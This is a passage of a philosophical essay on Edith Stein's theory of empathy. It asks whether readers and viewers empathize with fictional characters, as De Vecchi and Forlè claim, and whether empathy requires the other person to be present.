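De Vecchi and Forlè (2019), in *Phenomenological Distinctions Between Empathy De Vivo and Empathy in Fiction*, agree that testimony of this kind isn't enough for empathy. If John tells you that Dan is sad, you know about Dan's sadness without perceiving it, so you aren't empathizing with him. But they think we directly perceive the experiences of fictional characters, in novels as well as films. In their view, empathy with characters has the same structure as empathy with real people and differs only in being less vivid.

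One of their arguments is that Stein doesn't require the empathizer and target to interact. You can empathize with someone who doesn't know you are watching, so a character's inability to respond to you shouldn't matter. That is true, but the person you watch unnoticed is still there to be seen, unlike a fictional character.

They also argue that a well-made novel presents a situation, not just a series of pieces of information, so that readers can follow a character's feeling to its reasons, as in Stein's second step. For example, you can fully empathize with an anxious train passenger only if you grasp that he has lost his ticket and know that passengers need one. An author who sets a story in a distant or invented world has to supply more of this background.

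This explains well why some novels help us understand their characters better than others do. But every sentence in a novel tells the reader something, as John does, and adding more sentences doesn't let the reader perceive the character. A good novel seems to bring a character before us, and the natural explanation is that it helps us imagine her. De Vecchi and Forlè deny that imagination is necessary, but they don't explain what else would give the reader something to perceive. Zahavi's comparison of ways to get to know Angel Falls also counts against them, since he treats reading about the waterfall as less direct than seeing a photograph of it. They mention that he is sceptical about empathy with fictional characters.

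A film does show a living body, but the body is the actor's. If the actor feels no grief while she cries, the audience can't perceive any in her. They perceive what she does and imagine that a grieving woman is doing it.

Stein's comparison of mental acts suggests that empathizing with a real person differs from responding to a fictional character in more than vividness. A reader doesn't take the character's grief to be real, so in this respect reading a novel is closer to imagining than to empathizing. A character in a good novel can also be more vivid to readers than their neighbors are, so vividness is a poor way to tell the two apart.

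De Vecchi and Forlè describe a further difference that matters a good deal on Stein's account. A real person can always show you something new, but a character offers only what the author has put into the book, so you have less chance to check your understanding of her. They add that you are less likely to be misled, because a character can deceive other characters but not the reader. This overlooks novels whose narrators lie to their readers. A later chapter can expose the lie, but once you have finished the book, you can't ask the narrator anything.

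### What depends on the answer

Simulation theorists often describe empathy as imagining oneself in another person's place. As Svenaeus notes, we could do this with someone who is out of the room, dead or fictional. If empathy requires the other person to be present, these standard examples involve a different activity. Stein could still value that activity, and Svenaeus stresses that her theory allows that literature and imagination deepen our understanding of other people, so the dispute is partly about whether to call the activity empathy.

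The answer also affects how much Dullstein's reconciliation can cover. De Vignemont and Jacob hold that a mother who hears from a school secretary that her son is in pain can fully empathize with him. Stein's account rules this out, because the mother has neither seen nor heard him. Dullstein points out this difference herself. Because of it, Stein's second step can cover at most those of de Vignemont and Jacob's cases that begin with perceiving the other person.

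If empathy doesn't require presence, it can begin with a letter or a telephone call as well as with perception. Zahavi could accept this and still hold that perceiving others is the most basic way of understanding them. Someone who had never perceived another person's grief would presumably get little from a letter about a weeping neighbour. But that doesn't mean we have to perceive each person we empathize with. Similarly, someone who knows what red looks like can understand a description of a red barn she has never seen.

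It also seems too strict to require that the other person be present throughout. Suppose you leave your grieving friend's kitchen, and on the bus home it occurs to you why she put out three cups for the two of you. You are still trying to understand the same grief, and it would be strange to say that you stopped empathizing when you left. But for the moment she can't correct you. The third cup may have been for her father, or she may have been expecting her sister, and you won't know until you ask.
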